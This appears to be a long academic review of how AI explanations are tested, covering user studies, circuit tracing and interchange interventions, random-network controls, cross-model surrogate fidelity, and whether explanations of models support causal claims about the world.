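Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, ran a similar test with 177 people, who also rated how helpful each explanation was. They rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful but predicted the app's decisions equally well with either kind. Every group received explanations, so we can't tell whether either kind improved predictions. In a second experiment, 173 other people decided whether they themselves would drive. Their decisions agreed with the app's more often after counterfactual explanations,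 but the difference was small, and agreement was higher after causal explanations in 6 of the 16 cases.

Participants' knowledge of drinking helped them predict the app when its decisions agreed with that knowledge and hindered them when they did not. Half of the participants worked with the same formula presented as an app for chemical safety, in which units of alcohol became pH and drinking time became exposure time. In the first experiment, people were right 66 per cent of the time about alcohol and 56 per cent about chemicals. Celar and Byrne then reversed all the app's decisions and ran two more experiments, with 184 and 186 people, in which participants did worse on alcohol than on chemicals.

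An engineer looking for faults is in the second situation, because she needs to notice where the model departs from common sense. Results from models that behave sensibly may therefore overestimate how much explanations would help her. For the same reason, it matters that Hase and Bansal, like Colin and colleagues, made the target wrong half the time.

### Feeling that one understands

Asking users whether they understand an explanation is much easier than testing what they infer from it, but less reliable, because people overestimate how well they understand how things work. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain a device step by step, and fell again after a question such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying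 forwards. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found a similar illusion among users of a system that predicts whether borrowers will default. A refused applicant could therefore honestly report that she understands the bank's explanation and still be wrong about what would get her approved.

Several of the experiments measured both users' feelings and their performance, and the two often did not match. In the drink-driving study by Warren and colleagues, the counterfactual group was clearly more satisfied with its explanations than the causal group, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The causal group gave slightly lower ratings than people who had received no explanation. A designer who relied on ratings would have dropped the causal explanations, even though people who read them predicted the app's output at least as well as the control group.

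Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the network had given its answer. For the film reviews, raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the student's chance of being right about the edited review. The range for incomes was almost the same. The ratings might be slightly informative, but they can't replace a test.

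A false sense of understanding can also do harm. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with an app that recommended insulin doses. People who saw rules explaining the app's advice reported a better understanding of the app than people who saw none. But they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

Professional experience doesn't reliably protect people from this. Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using tools that chart global and local explanations of a model that predicted people's incomes. The tools seemed to encourage quick verdicts, and many of the data scientists judged the model by whether they could tell a plausible story about the charts, when they should have used the charts to look for problems. Data scientists choose and interpret explanations for other people, so their mistakes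 could affect many users.

Small studies often rely heavily on ratings. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) used a graph of which kinds of unit affect which others as a surrogate for programs that play a strategy game. Eight experienced players gave it average ratings above 4 out of 5 on most measures of explanation quality and on every measure of trust. Those ratings are weak evidence that the players understood the programs.

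Zhang and colleagues also tested players by asking what would happen a few steps later in the game. Players got 8 out of 8 answers right with the graph and 4 out of 8 with SHAP scores. If each player answered one question of each kind, as these totals suggest, four did better with the graph and none did worse. Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided one time in eight. Players could look back at earlier moments only when using SHAP, and nobody answered without an explanation. Zhang and colleagues rightly call the study exploratory. The questions were about what would happen next, so they didn't test whether players could use the graph's arrows to predict the effect of a change.

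### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now ask language models to predict a model's behaviour instead. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether people and language models predict another model's behaviour better after reading that model's explanations of its own answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare such explanations with feature attributions put into words. Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped more with tasks requiring skill than with those requiring knowledge, so their usefulness may also depend on the task.

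A language model can be a poor substitute for a person, though. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can bypass the explanations. A simulator that resembles the target might predict the target's answer just by answering the question itself, which would make a worthless explanation appear to work. Testing the simulator without explanations would expose this, but if it already predicts 95 per cent of the answers correctly, even an excellent explanation can hardly improve its score. Even a high score cannot show whether a refused applicant would understand the same explanation.

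### Finding out what went wrong

People may do badly with an explanation because it is wrong, because its display is confusing, or because they lack some knowledge or pay too little attention. Researchers can't tell which from the scores alone, but they can narrow down the cause by working out which answer the explanation implies for each question and checking how often people gave it.

Suppose refused applicants read surrogate B, and 65 per cent of them correctly judge the effect of clearing a default. B implies the right answer for 93 per cent of the applicants, so at least 28 per cent gave an answer that B doesn't imply. Improving B's fidelity would do little to help them. But if a surrogate implied the right answer for only 65 per cent, and readers followed it exactly, redesigning the page wouldn't help. In the film review example, LIME's weights implied the wrong answer, so readers who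 followed them more closely would probably have done worse.

Researchers can separate the effect of the display from the effect of the reader by keeping the content fixed and varying only one of the two. The message about the odd apartment varied the display. One of Zhang and colleagues' players thought two arrows in the graph contradicted each other, until the experimenter explained that they represented a trade-off between two kinds of unit. The player could then use the same graph correctly, which suggests that a short lesson would have prevented the mistake. Memory can also be the problem. Some of Hase and Bansal's students had trouble remembering what they had learned when they had to make predictions, so Colin and colleagues let people look back at the examples.

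Even a well-designed experiment covers only certain people and questions. Colin and colleagues paid their participants $1.40 for five to eight minutes' work. An applicant who needs the loan might study her explanation all evening and learn more from it, or she might be too upset to read it carefully. Participants also usually answer questions the researchers chose, whereas the applicant has to think of the changes herself.

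In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a test closer to her situation, in which people edit an input to change the model's output. Hase and Bansal decided against it because it is harder to run with many people. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less accurate at producing such a change than at predicting an output, which is some evidence that the test is also harder to pass. The bank could easily run it by giving some refused applicants the surrogate and others only the decision, asking each of them to write a realistic application that would succeed, and running those applications through its network.

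## Interventions inside neural networks

A refused applicant can change only the entries on her form, but the bank's engineers can also change the network. To stop it from using past defaults, they need to know which internal parts carry that information and what would happen if they switched those parts off. LIME and SHAP cannot provide this information because they work only from inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, instead build surrogates of the network's internal steps and test these surrogates by changing those steps.

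### Replacing part of a language model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such surrogates for two language models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small research model with 18 layers. A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. In a typical layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called an MLP then processes the information at each position.

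Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using units that are easier to read. They call these units features, although unlike the entries on a loan form they are inside the model. Each internal feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

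$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \text{a penalty for active features},$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the real output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation. The penalty keeps most features switched off. In the largest transcoder for the small model, only about 88 of 10 million features were active at a typical token. The researchers label a feature mainly by looking at the texts that activate it.

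Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers used only harder prompts, which the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably better. Still, a surrogate that often predicts a different token is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

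They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's at every layer and position. Then they add these differences back as constants, called error terms, and hold the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their values from that run. The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.

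With attention held fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the error terms. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and a weight $w_{s \to t}$ connects it to feature $t$, it contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the output. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph accounts for by about a fifth.

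### An exact match by construction

The error terms give the local replacement model perfect fidelity on its prompt, however bad the transcoder is. Suppose the bank's network gives an applicant 10 points. One replacement model attributes 7 points to an internal feature for debt and has an error term of 3. Another attributes 1 point to that feature and has an error term of 9. Both give exactly 10, but if an engineer switches the debt feature off, the first implies that 3 points will remain and the second implies 9. To find out whether either is right, she has to make the change in the real network.

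Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original model. In their graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Later features combined the two results to give 95. The researchers reversed the activity of each group of features in turn. Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit features but left the size estimate mostly intact, as the graph implied.

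The model then answered 98, as it would if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which steps depended on which, but it was not a reliable way to predict the new answer.

Some of these tests are also easier to pass than they appear. When researchers suppress feature A, they remove its contribution from the model's state. Feature B depends on that state through the same fixed weights that they used to draw the arrow from A to B, so B is almost certain to change as the graph implies. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this. Researchers learn more by checking whether the change in B then affects feature C and the output as expected.

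Researchers switched off every feature in the graph across 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs identify strong connections, but the comparison used absolute values, so it didn't test whether the graph correctly showed which features excite others and which suppress them. Some of the correlation may also come from the direct connections, which were almost certain to be confirmed.

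A broader test compared how the local replacement model and the original responded to the same change. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The differences then grew with each layer. Larger transcoders matched the original's outputs more often, but they were slightly worse at reproducing the direction of the response and worse at reproducing its size. Choosing the transcoder with the best match rate could therefore give a worse guide to the effects of interventions, as happened with surrogates A and B.

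The interventions in the case studies were coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, often had to push them to negative values to get a noticeable effect, and typically reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. A graph is easier to confirm this way than by testing single features at fixed layers.

### What the graphs leave out

A graph does not show why the model attended to one part of the prompt and not another, because attention is held fixed. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced Haiku's answer, "B", to features that respond to the correct option. It did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, which is what most readers would want to know.

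Error terms can also dominate the graph. The model refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for a program that steals passwords. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace the refusal to anything in the request.

The transcoder also simplifies some steps by design. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer version merges such chains, which makes its graphs much easier to read. But if the original model does work through a chain, an engineer using the simpler graph would not know she could interrupt it halfway.

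In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* released software for making these graphs for models with public weights, so outsiders can repeat the tests. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method where researchers already know how the model works. This check is useful because it compares a graph with an independent account of the mechanism, rather than only with interventions based on the graph.

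### Swapping activity between two runs

Other researchers hypothesize what steps a network follows, then look for those steps inside it. Their main test, the interchange intervention, copies part of the network's activity from one run into another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and an engineer thinks it first computes $x + y$, stores the result in unit U, and then adds $z$.

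She runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (4, 5, 6), during which U should hold 9. She then runs (1, 2, 3) again, but replaces U's activity with its activity from the (4, 5, 6) run. If she is right, the output will be $9 + 3 = 12$. If U holds only $x$, and $y$ reaches the output by another route, the output will be $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$.

The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps, across many pairs of inputs, after which the network gives the output that the hypothesis implies. Geiger and colleagues (2025) use it to judge whether a simple causal model matches a network. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, this accuracy equals one minus the explanation's risk when all the questions are about swaps and have equal weight.

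The score depends on which pairs the engineer chooses. If U holds only $x$, her hypothesis still gives the right output whenever the two runs have the same $y$. With digits from 0 to 9 drawn at random, that happens one time in ten. With only zeros and ones, it happens half the time, so a score of 50 per cent would be weak evidence for her hypothesis.

A hypothesis can score much higher and still be seriously wrong. In the earlier network, units $M_1$ and $M_2$ both copy the default entry, and either is enough for a refusal. An engineer who thinks that only $M_1$ matters will expect an approval when she takes a refused applicant and copies in $M_1$'s activity from an approved one, but $M_2$ still causes a refusal. If 10 per cent of applicants have a default and she pairs them at random, this happens in $0.1 \times 0.9 = 9$ per cent of swaps, so her hypothesis scores 91 per cent. Yet it fails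 every time the swap is meant to reverse a refusal, which is the only change she cares about.

### Several explanations for one network

An explanation with a perfect score may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute simple true-or-false formulas. The networks were small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits (parts of the network) could each reproduce the whole network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

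Different algorithms can explain the same behaviour. A network that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is true might check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Or it might check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". Both algorithms give the same output for every input, so the difference matters only to someone who wants to edit an intermediate step.

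*Dead Salmons* adds that many incompatible circuits remained even when Méloux and colleagues kept only the smallest ones that reproduced the behaviour. The result comes from tiny networks, and nobody can list every explanation of a large language model. But larger networks have far more parts to combine, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear in them.

The way researchers match a hypothesis to a network can make this problem worse. They rarely find a variable such as $x + y$ stored in one unit, so they look for a combination of units that represents it. Suppose an early layer of the adding network only holds copies of $x$ and $y$, and later layers do all the adding. An engineer can still describe the early layer by two quantities, $x + y$ and $y$. In the run on (1, 2, 3), she sets the first quantity to 9, its value in the run on (4, 5, 6), and leaves $y$ at 2. This makes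 $x$ equal to 7, and the later layers compute $7 + 2 + 3 = 12$.

That is the output her hypothesis implies, and the same will happen for every pair of inputs, so her hypothesis scores 100 per cent at a layer where the network has not added anything. She has learned something true about what this unusual edit would do, but this layer is the wrong place to repair the network's addition.

This example needed only addition and subtraction. If researchers allow more complicated ways of combining units, the combination itself can perform more of the computation that they attribute to the network. *Dead Salmons* cites Sutter and colleagues (2025), who showed that such methods can produce explanations even for untrained networks with random weights.

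### Comparison with a random network

An obvious safeguard is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. *Dead Salmons* turns this into a statistical test. Researchers make $B$ copies with the same structure but random weights, apply their whole method to each copy, and count how many copies, $k$, give a score at least as good as the real network's. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

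With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the real network has to beat all of them to pass at the usual 5 per cent level.

*Dead Salmons* tested probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers beat those on the copies.

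Despite these results, BERT's other layers may still contain information about sentiment or grammar. Much of that information is already in the words and remains after they pass through random layers, so finding it in a layer does not show that the network worked it out. The control can also support the claim that a network has worked something out, as a third experiment shows. In Pythia-160m, another small language model, probes for the locations of places did significantly better in the final layers than in copies that kept the original word representations but had random layers after them.

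The test is less practical for attribution graphs, because a transcoder has to be trained again for each randomised copy of the model. *Dead Salmons* says that such controls often need little computation, which is true of probes. For a model with 9 billion parameters, however, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder takes about 3,800 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, so twenty copies would take about 77,000 hours. Researchers could use one or two randomised copies for comparison, but that would not be a formal test. Some comparison seems necessary, because Heap and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders, and found apparently interpretable features in random networks.

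Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. The explanation that names only $M_1$ would pass, because a random network is very unlikely to refuse exactly the applicants with a default. The control is useful for ruling out an explanation that would fit almost any network, but not for deciding between two explanations that both fit this one.

### Whether there is a mechanism to be faithful to

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that there is a fact about how a network works, even if several explanations pass every test. A trained network reaches its output through a definite series of internal computations, which exist whether or not anyone has described them. An explanation can therefore match these computations as well as the outputs. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful, over a given set of inputs,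 to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the network's activations there.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard is clear and would rule out many surrogates that only imitate outputs, but taken literally it is too weak. Ameisen's local replacement model uses error terms to match the original's activity at every layer on its prompt, yet it can still respond differently to an intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi later describe the requirement as a match in causal structure at each stage, which is better. Their definition needs to cover what the activity would be after a change, as well as what it is.

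They also use "mechanistic interpretability" only for explanations that refer to real parts of the network, as opposed to those that may use idealizations. This seems to leave less room for the deliberate falsehoods that Fleisher defends. But like Nyrup and Robinson, they accept that what counts as a good explanation, including how precise it must be, depends on its users and their purposes. Whether an explanation matches the network to a stated precision can still be a matter of fact, even though no single precision is right for everyone.

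The mechanism is still not easy to find. *Dead Salmons* argues that anyone who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from other candidates.

### Explaining a closed model with an open one

All these tests require access to a network's internals, which the makers of most leading language models don't give to outsiders. Researchers often study open models instead and hope the findings also apply to closed ones. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model can stand in for another, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Unlike LIME's surrogates, these stand-ins were not fitted to their targets.

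Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. For each model they computed the log-odds of the answer, $\ell = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$, which outsiders can get from any provider that reveals the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much $\ell$ changed. For each pair of models, they measured agreement by $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's results that a straight-line fit to the other's can account for. These are the medians, including a version that deleted single words:

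| What the two models agree about | Deleting sentences | Deleting words |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| How each deletion changes the answer | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| How much attention each part of the text gets | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| How large the internal change is after a deletion | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| How far that change points towards "yes" or "no" | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The last three rows require access to the models' internals, so they cover only open models. Two models can agree on most answers and still respond quite differently to the same change. The figure for sentences was 0.45, but repeated measurements suggest it could have been at least 0.91 if the models had responded alike.

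The gap between the first two rows is harder to interpret. Much of the agreement on answers comes from the models distinguishing true statements from false ones. Among questions whose correct answer is yes, agreement was 0.50 on answers and 0.43 on the effects of deletions; among those whose correct answer is no, it was 0.41 and 0.43. On questions that both models got right, the models agreed more on the effects of deletions than on answers. Part of that reversal probably arises because choosing questions with similar answers leaves less variation to explain, and Chlenski and colleagues present it only as a diagnostic.

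The attention results give reason not to judge models by how similar they look inside. Any two of the open models paid attention to almost the same parts of the text, but one model's attention accounted for well under 1 per cent of the variation in how another responded to deletions. The best internal measure accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the closed models' responses. The open models' responses to deletions accounted for 40 per cent, and they can be measured without looking inside the models.

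An open model can still be useful for some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of cases where a single sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen picked the right one 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for matching words and 29 per cent for chance. In the other cases it was right only 47 per cent of the time. Keeping only the cases where Qwen was most confident in its answer did not improve the result.

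However, anyone who can run this test can also find out which sentence matters by deleting sentences from GPT-4o's prompt, so they don't need Qwen for that. A stand-in would be most valuable for questions about the closed model's internal steps, which outsiders cannot test. Outsiders could not run even the deletion test on the Claude and GPT-5 families, which do not come with token probabilities. Where they can run it, a poor match is a good reason to reject an open model as a guide, but a close match would not show that the two models share a mechanism.

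## Explanations read as claims about the world

A surrogate that supports correct judgements about the bank's network can still support false ones about borrowers. The bank built the network to predict repayment, so someone who learns what would change its answer may think she has learned what would make people repay.

In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect Covid-19 from chest x-rays. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes how heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The heat maps were therefore right about the networks, but changing a marker doesn't change whether the patient is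 infected. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, which the markers helped to distinguish. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance.

### Office plants and salaries

It is easier to mistake a feature an AI system uses for a cause when the connection is less absurd than that between a letter's position on an x-ray and Covid. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors. Some could plausibly raise his pay, such as an advanced degree, and some looked irrelevant, such as owning an office plant. Others, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to be effects of a high salary than causes of one.

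The first experiment had 93 participants. A control group of 30 heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect employees with it to earn more, and how confident they were. They also rated whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary. This last rating measured causal belief.

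People who read the explanations gave higher recommendation ratings than either of the other groups (both p < 0.001), which did not differ reliably from each other (p = 0.74). Hearing about the AI's prediction made people expect a stronger association between the factors and pay (p = 0.03), but adding explanations did not significantly strengthen that expectation (p = 0.36). So the explanations seem to have changed what people thought would affect pay, not just how well they thought the factors predicted it. The explanations made no significant difference for the degree or for working in the private or public sector, probably because people already thought these affected pay.

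The effect was small. Tešić and Hahn give an effect size of 0.03, meaning that group membership accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation. That figure fits their test statistic only if the test treated all 837 ratings as independent, but each person gave nine ratings. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so the p-values may be too low. However, a second experiment with 271 new participants found the same pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

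The second experiment also tested a corrective note, which about half of the participants in each group read. For those who saw explanations, the note warned that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors might not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations also described correlations. Among these people, the note lowered the recommendation ratings (p = 0.01), which then no longer differed significantly from the ratings given by people who had seen only the prediction. It had no significant effect on any other rating or group. This result comes from one comparison between groups of 46 and 44 people, and the concern about the p-values applies here too.

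Lower ratings are not always more accurate, either. The note seemed to lower them for almost every factor, but it didn't help people distinguish an advanced degree, which might really help Tom, from an office plant. It also described the explanations as correlational, although each one made a causal claim about the AI system. A refused applicant who read a similar note might conclude that paying off her debt wouldn't change the bank's decision. Unlike most other experiments with users, Tešić and Hahn's did not ask what the system would predict after a change, so we don't know whether the note damaged that judgement. A better note might say that buying a plant would change the prediction but probably not the salary.

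### Evidence that ties a model to the world

Scientists often train a network because they want to learn about the phenomenon it predicts. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. The paper asks what a model can explain about the world, whereas the SIDEs she developed later test explanations of models.

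Her example of a simple model is Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation. Two types of actor live on a grid, and an actor moves to the nearest empty space if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other type. The grid ends up segregated even though every actor would accept being in a local minority. This shows how segregation could arise without institutional racism. To claim that it did arise this way in a real city, researchers needed evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours influence where they move, and knowing the simulation's programming language would not have helped. Limited evidence of this influence appeared years later.

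Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin, and doctors already have extensive evidence linking the appearance of moles to cancer. Another, called deep patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It did badly on diabetes without complications, which its developers attributed to routine screening. Sullivan infers that the network partly relied on doctors' decisions to order tests, and ordering fewer tests would not prevent disease.

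The last network distinguished gay from straight people with 91 per cent accuracy for men and 83 per cent for women when given five photographs of each person from dating sites. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which are not evidence about prenatal hormones. In Sullivan's view, the networks are equally opaque, and differences in the evidence behind them explain why some help us understand more than others.

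The comparison is persuasive, but the melanoma network shows that the evidence has to fit the question. Lightening a mole in a photograph might change the network's prediction, but it would not affect the cancer. Evidence can therefore justify using a mole's appearance to decide on a biopsy without showing how to prevent melanoma.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, raise a related doubt about AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures from amino acid sequences. Much good evidence connects it to real proteins, yet it does not explain why they fold as they do. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, concludes that the real obstacle is "mechanism uncertainty", or not knowing which causal mechanisms lie behind the associations a model has found. Sullivan could answer that a link must support the particular claim someone is making. If so, much of this disagreement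 is about what to call the missing evidence.

But opacity matters more than her comparison suggests. Anyone who reads Schelling's rule knows that the hypothesis to test is about preferences. With deep patient, researchers have to find out what the network relies on before they can look for evidence that it matters to the disease. Sullivan accepts that they need some of this knowledge and thinks indirect methods, such as heat maps, can supply enough. If she is right, surrogates can help researchers choose which link to investigate.

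### A reliable model with a faithful explanation

Let $f$ be the process in the world, $h$ the model trained to predict its outcomes, and $g$ the surrogate that explains $h$. Reliability is how well the outputs of $h$ match the outcomes of $f$, and faithfulness is how well $g$ describes $h$. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect reliability and faithfulness cannot justify a claim about the structure of $f$, because neither involves comparing how $h$ works with how $f$ works.

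The problem with the x-ray markers was relatively easy to detect because the networks failed at new hospitals. But suppose radiographers everywhere positioned sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that detected the positioning would make the same predictions as one that detected the disease, so testing at more hospitals could not distinguish them. Someone would have to deliberately position a sick patient like a healthy one to reveal the difference.

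Oh and Jin also consider two models that match the real process on every possible input. One goes through the same internal steps as the process, and the other goes through different steps. Both are perfectly reliable and can have perfectly faithful explanations, but only the first model's explanation describes how the process works. A scientist who happened to have that model would believe something true about the process, but perfect reliability and faithfulness would not be a good reason to believe it.

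This argument is correct about internal mechanisms. But Oh and Jin also use "structure" to cover causal and counterfactual relations, and whether the argument holds for those depends on where the data came from. Suppose a drug always cures a disease, physiotherapy does nothing for it, and doctors have always given patients both treatments or neither. A network that uses only the physiotherapy entry predicts every recovery correctly, and a faithful explanation of it would lead doctors to recommend physiotherapy.

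Now suppose the doctors run a trial in which they assign each treatment by a separate coin toss. The physiotherapy network is then right about only half of the patients. If every combination of treatments appears in the trial, a network that is right about all of the patients has to respond to the drug and ignore the physiotherapy. A faithful explanation of that network therefore identifies the treatment that works.

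Oh and Jin could fairly reply that the coin tosses are evidence from outside the model, since a score of 100 per cent looks the same whether or not anyone randomised the treatments. They also list interventions among the things that could fill the gap. But knowing that doctors tossed coins is much easier than knowing the mechanism of a disease, so the argument is a serious objection to inferring causes from hospital archives or old loan records, and a much weaker one to inferring them from a trial.

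Oh and Jin also discuss scientists who build causal assumptions into a model so that its structure has to match the world's. A faithful explanation of the model may then describe the world correctly, but only because the scientists already assumed that structure. Oh and Jin conclude that explanations of models can suggest hypotheses about the world, provided other evidence supports them.

### Testing a hypothesis about caffeine

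Boge and Mosig are more interested in what scientists should do with such hypotheses. They argue that explanations of models can help people understand the world if researchers combine them with background knowledge and then test the resulting hypothesis on new evidence that could contradict it. In one of their examples, heat maps for a network that identified a tumour subtype highlighted regions rich in mucus. Pathologists already associated these regions with that subtype, so the maps fitted existing theory but offered nothing new to test.

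Their best example comes from drug research. Some chemical compounds act on one target, such as a particular enzyme, and others act on two. Feldmann and Bajorath (2021) trained classifiers to separate these groups for one pair of targets and then tested them on a different pair, where they typically did no better than guessing. This suggested that no general feature of a molecule makes it act on two targets.

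Feldmann and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for features specific to each pair of targets. They trained random forests, computed Shapley values for parts of each molecule, and marked the parts that most often supported a prediction of two targets. In several cases the marked atoms formed a recognisable structure, and in two compounds that structure was caffeine. A few compounds containing caffeine acted on only one target, and the forests misclassified almost all of them, which is good evidence that the forests were using caffeine.

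The hypothesis about the world is that certain compounds act on both targets because they contain caffeine. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a 2008 study by Pretorius and colleagues of a different class of compounds built around caffeine. These compounds acted on both the enzyme monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. Boge and Mosig conclude that the only reasonable explanation left was a connection between containing caffeine and acting on two targets.

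That conclusion is too strong. The earlier study makes it unlikely that the pattern was specific to the molecules in Feldmann's sample. But finding more caffeine compounds that act on both targets does not show what the same compounds would do without the caffeine. Chemists may have tested caffeine compounds on these two targets because they already suspected a connection, which would make such compounds common in the records. The misclassified compounds are evidence that the forests rely on caffeine, but they are also evidence that caffeine alone is not enough to make a compound act on two targets.

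A measure of explanatory power that Boge and Mosig take from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach shows what a better test would add. For a hypothesis $H$ and a result $E$, and taking the earlier evidence as given, it is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \text{not } E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means $H$ is irrelevant to the result. Suppose the caffeine hypothesis and one rival are equally likely initially. If the literature search had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding under the caffeine hypothesis and an 80 per cent chance under the rival, the caffeine hypothesis scores only 0.23. If a controlled comparison had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding under the caffeine hypothesis and a 10 per cent chance under the rival, the caffeine hypothesis scores 0.8.

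Boge and Mosig themselves suggest two such tests. Chemists could alter the caffeine part of a compound and see whether the compound still acts on both targets, or they could compare a varied group of compounds that contain caffeine with a varied group without it. The Shapley values would then have been useful for showing which part of the molecule to alter.

### Getting the loan and repaying it

The same distinction applies to the advice a bank gives a refused applicant. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the outcome the model was meant to predict. In the paper's example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops, but she would be just as infectious. A counterfactual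 explanation that recommended cough drops would be correct about the model.

Their method looks for the least costly action $a$ that makes the good outcome likely enough:

$$P(Y^{\text{post}} = 1 \mid do(a),\, x^{\text{pre}}) \ge \bar{\gamma}.$$

Here $Y^{\text{post}}$ is the real outcome after the action, $x^{\text{pre}}$ is what the bank or hospital knew beforehand, and $\bar{\gamma}$ is the required probability. The method considers only actions on causes of the outcome, so it might recommend a vaccination but never cough drops. It needs much more information than a surrogate does, including at least which variables affect which others. It also requires that no unmeasured common causes interfere.

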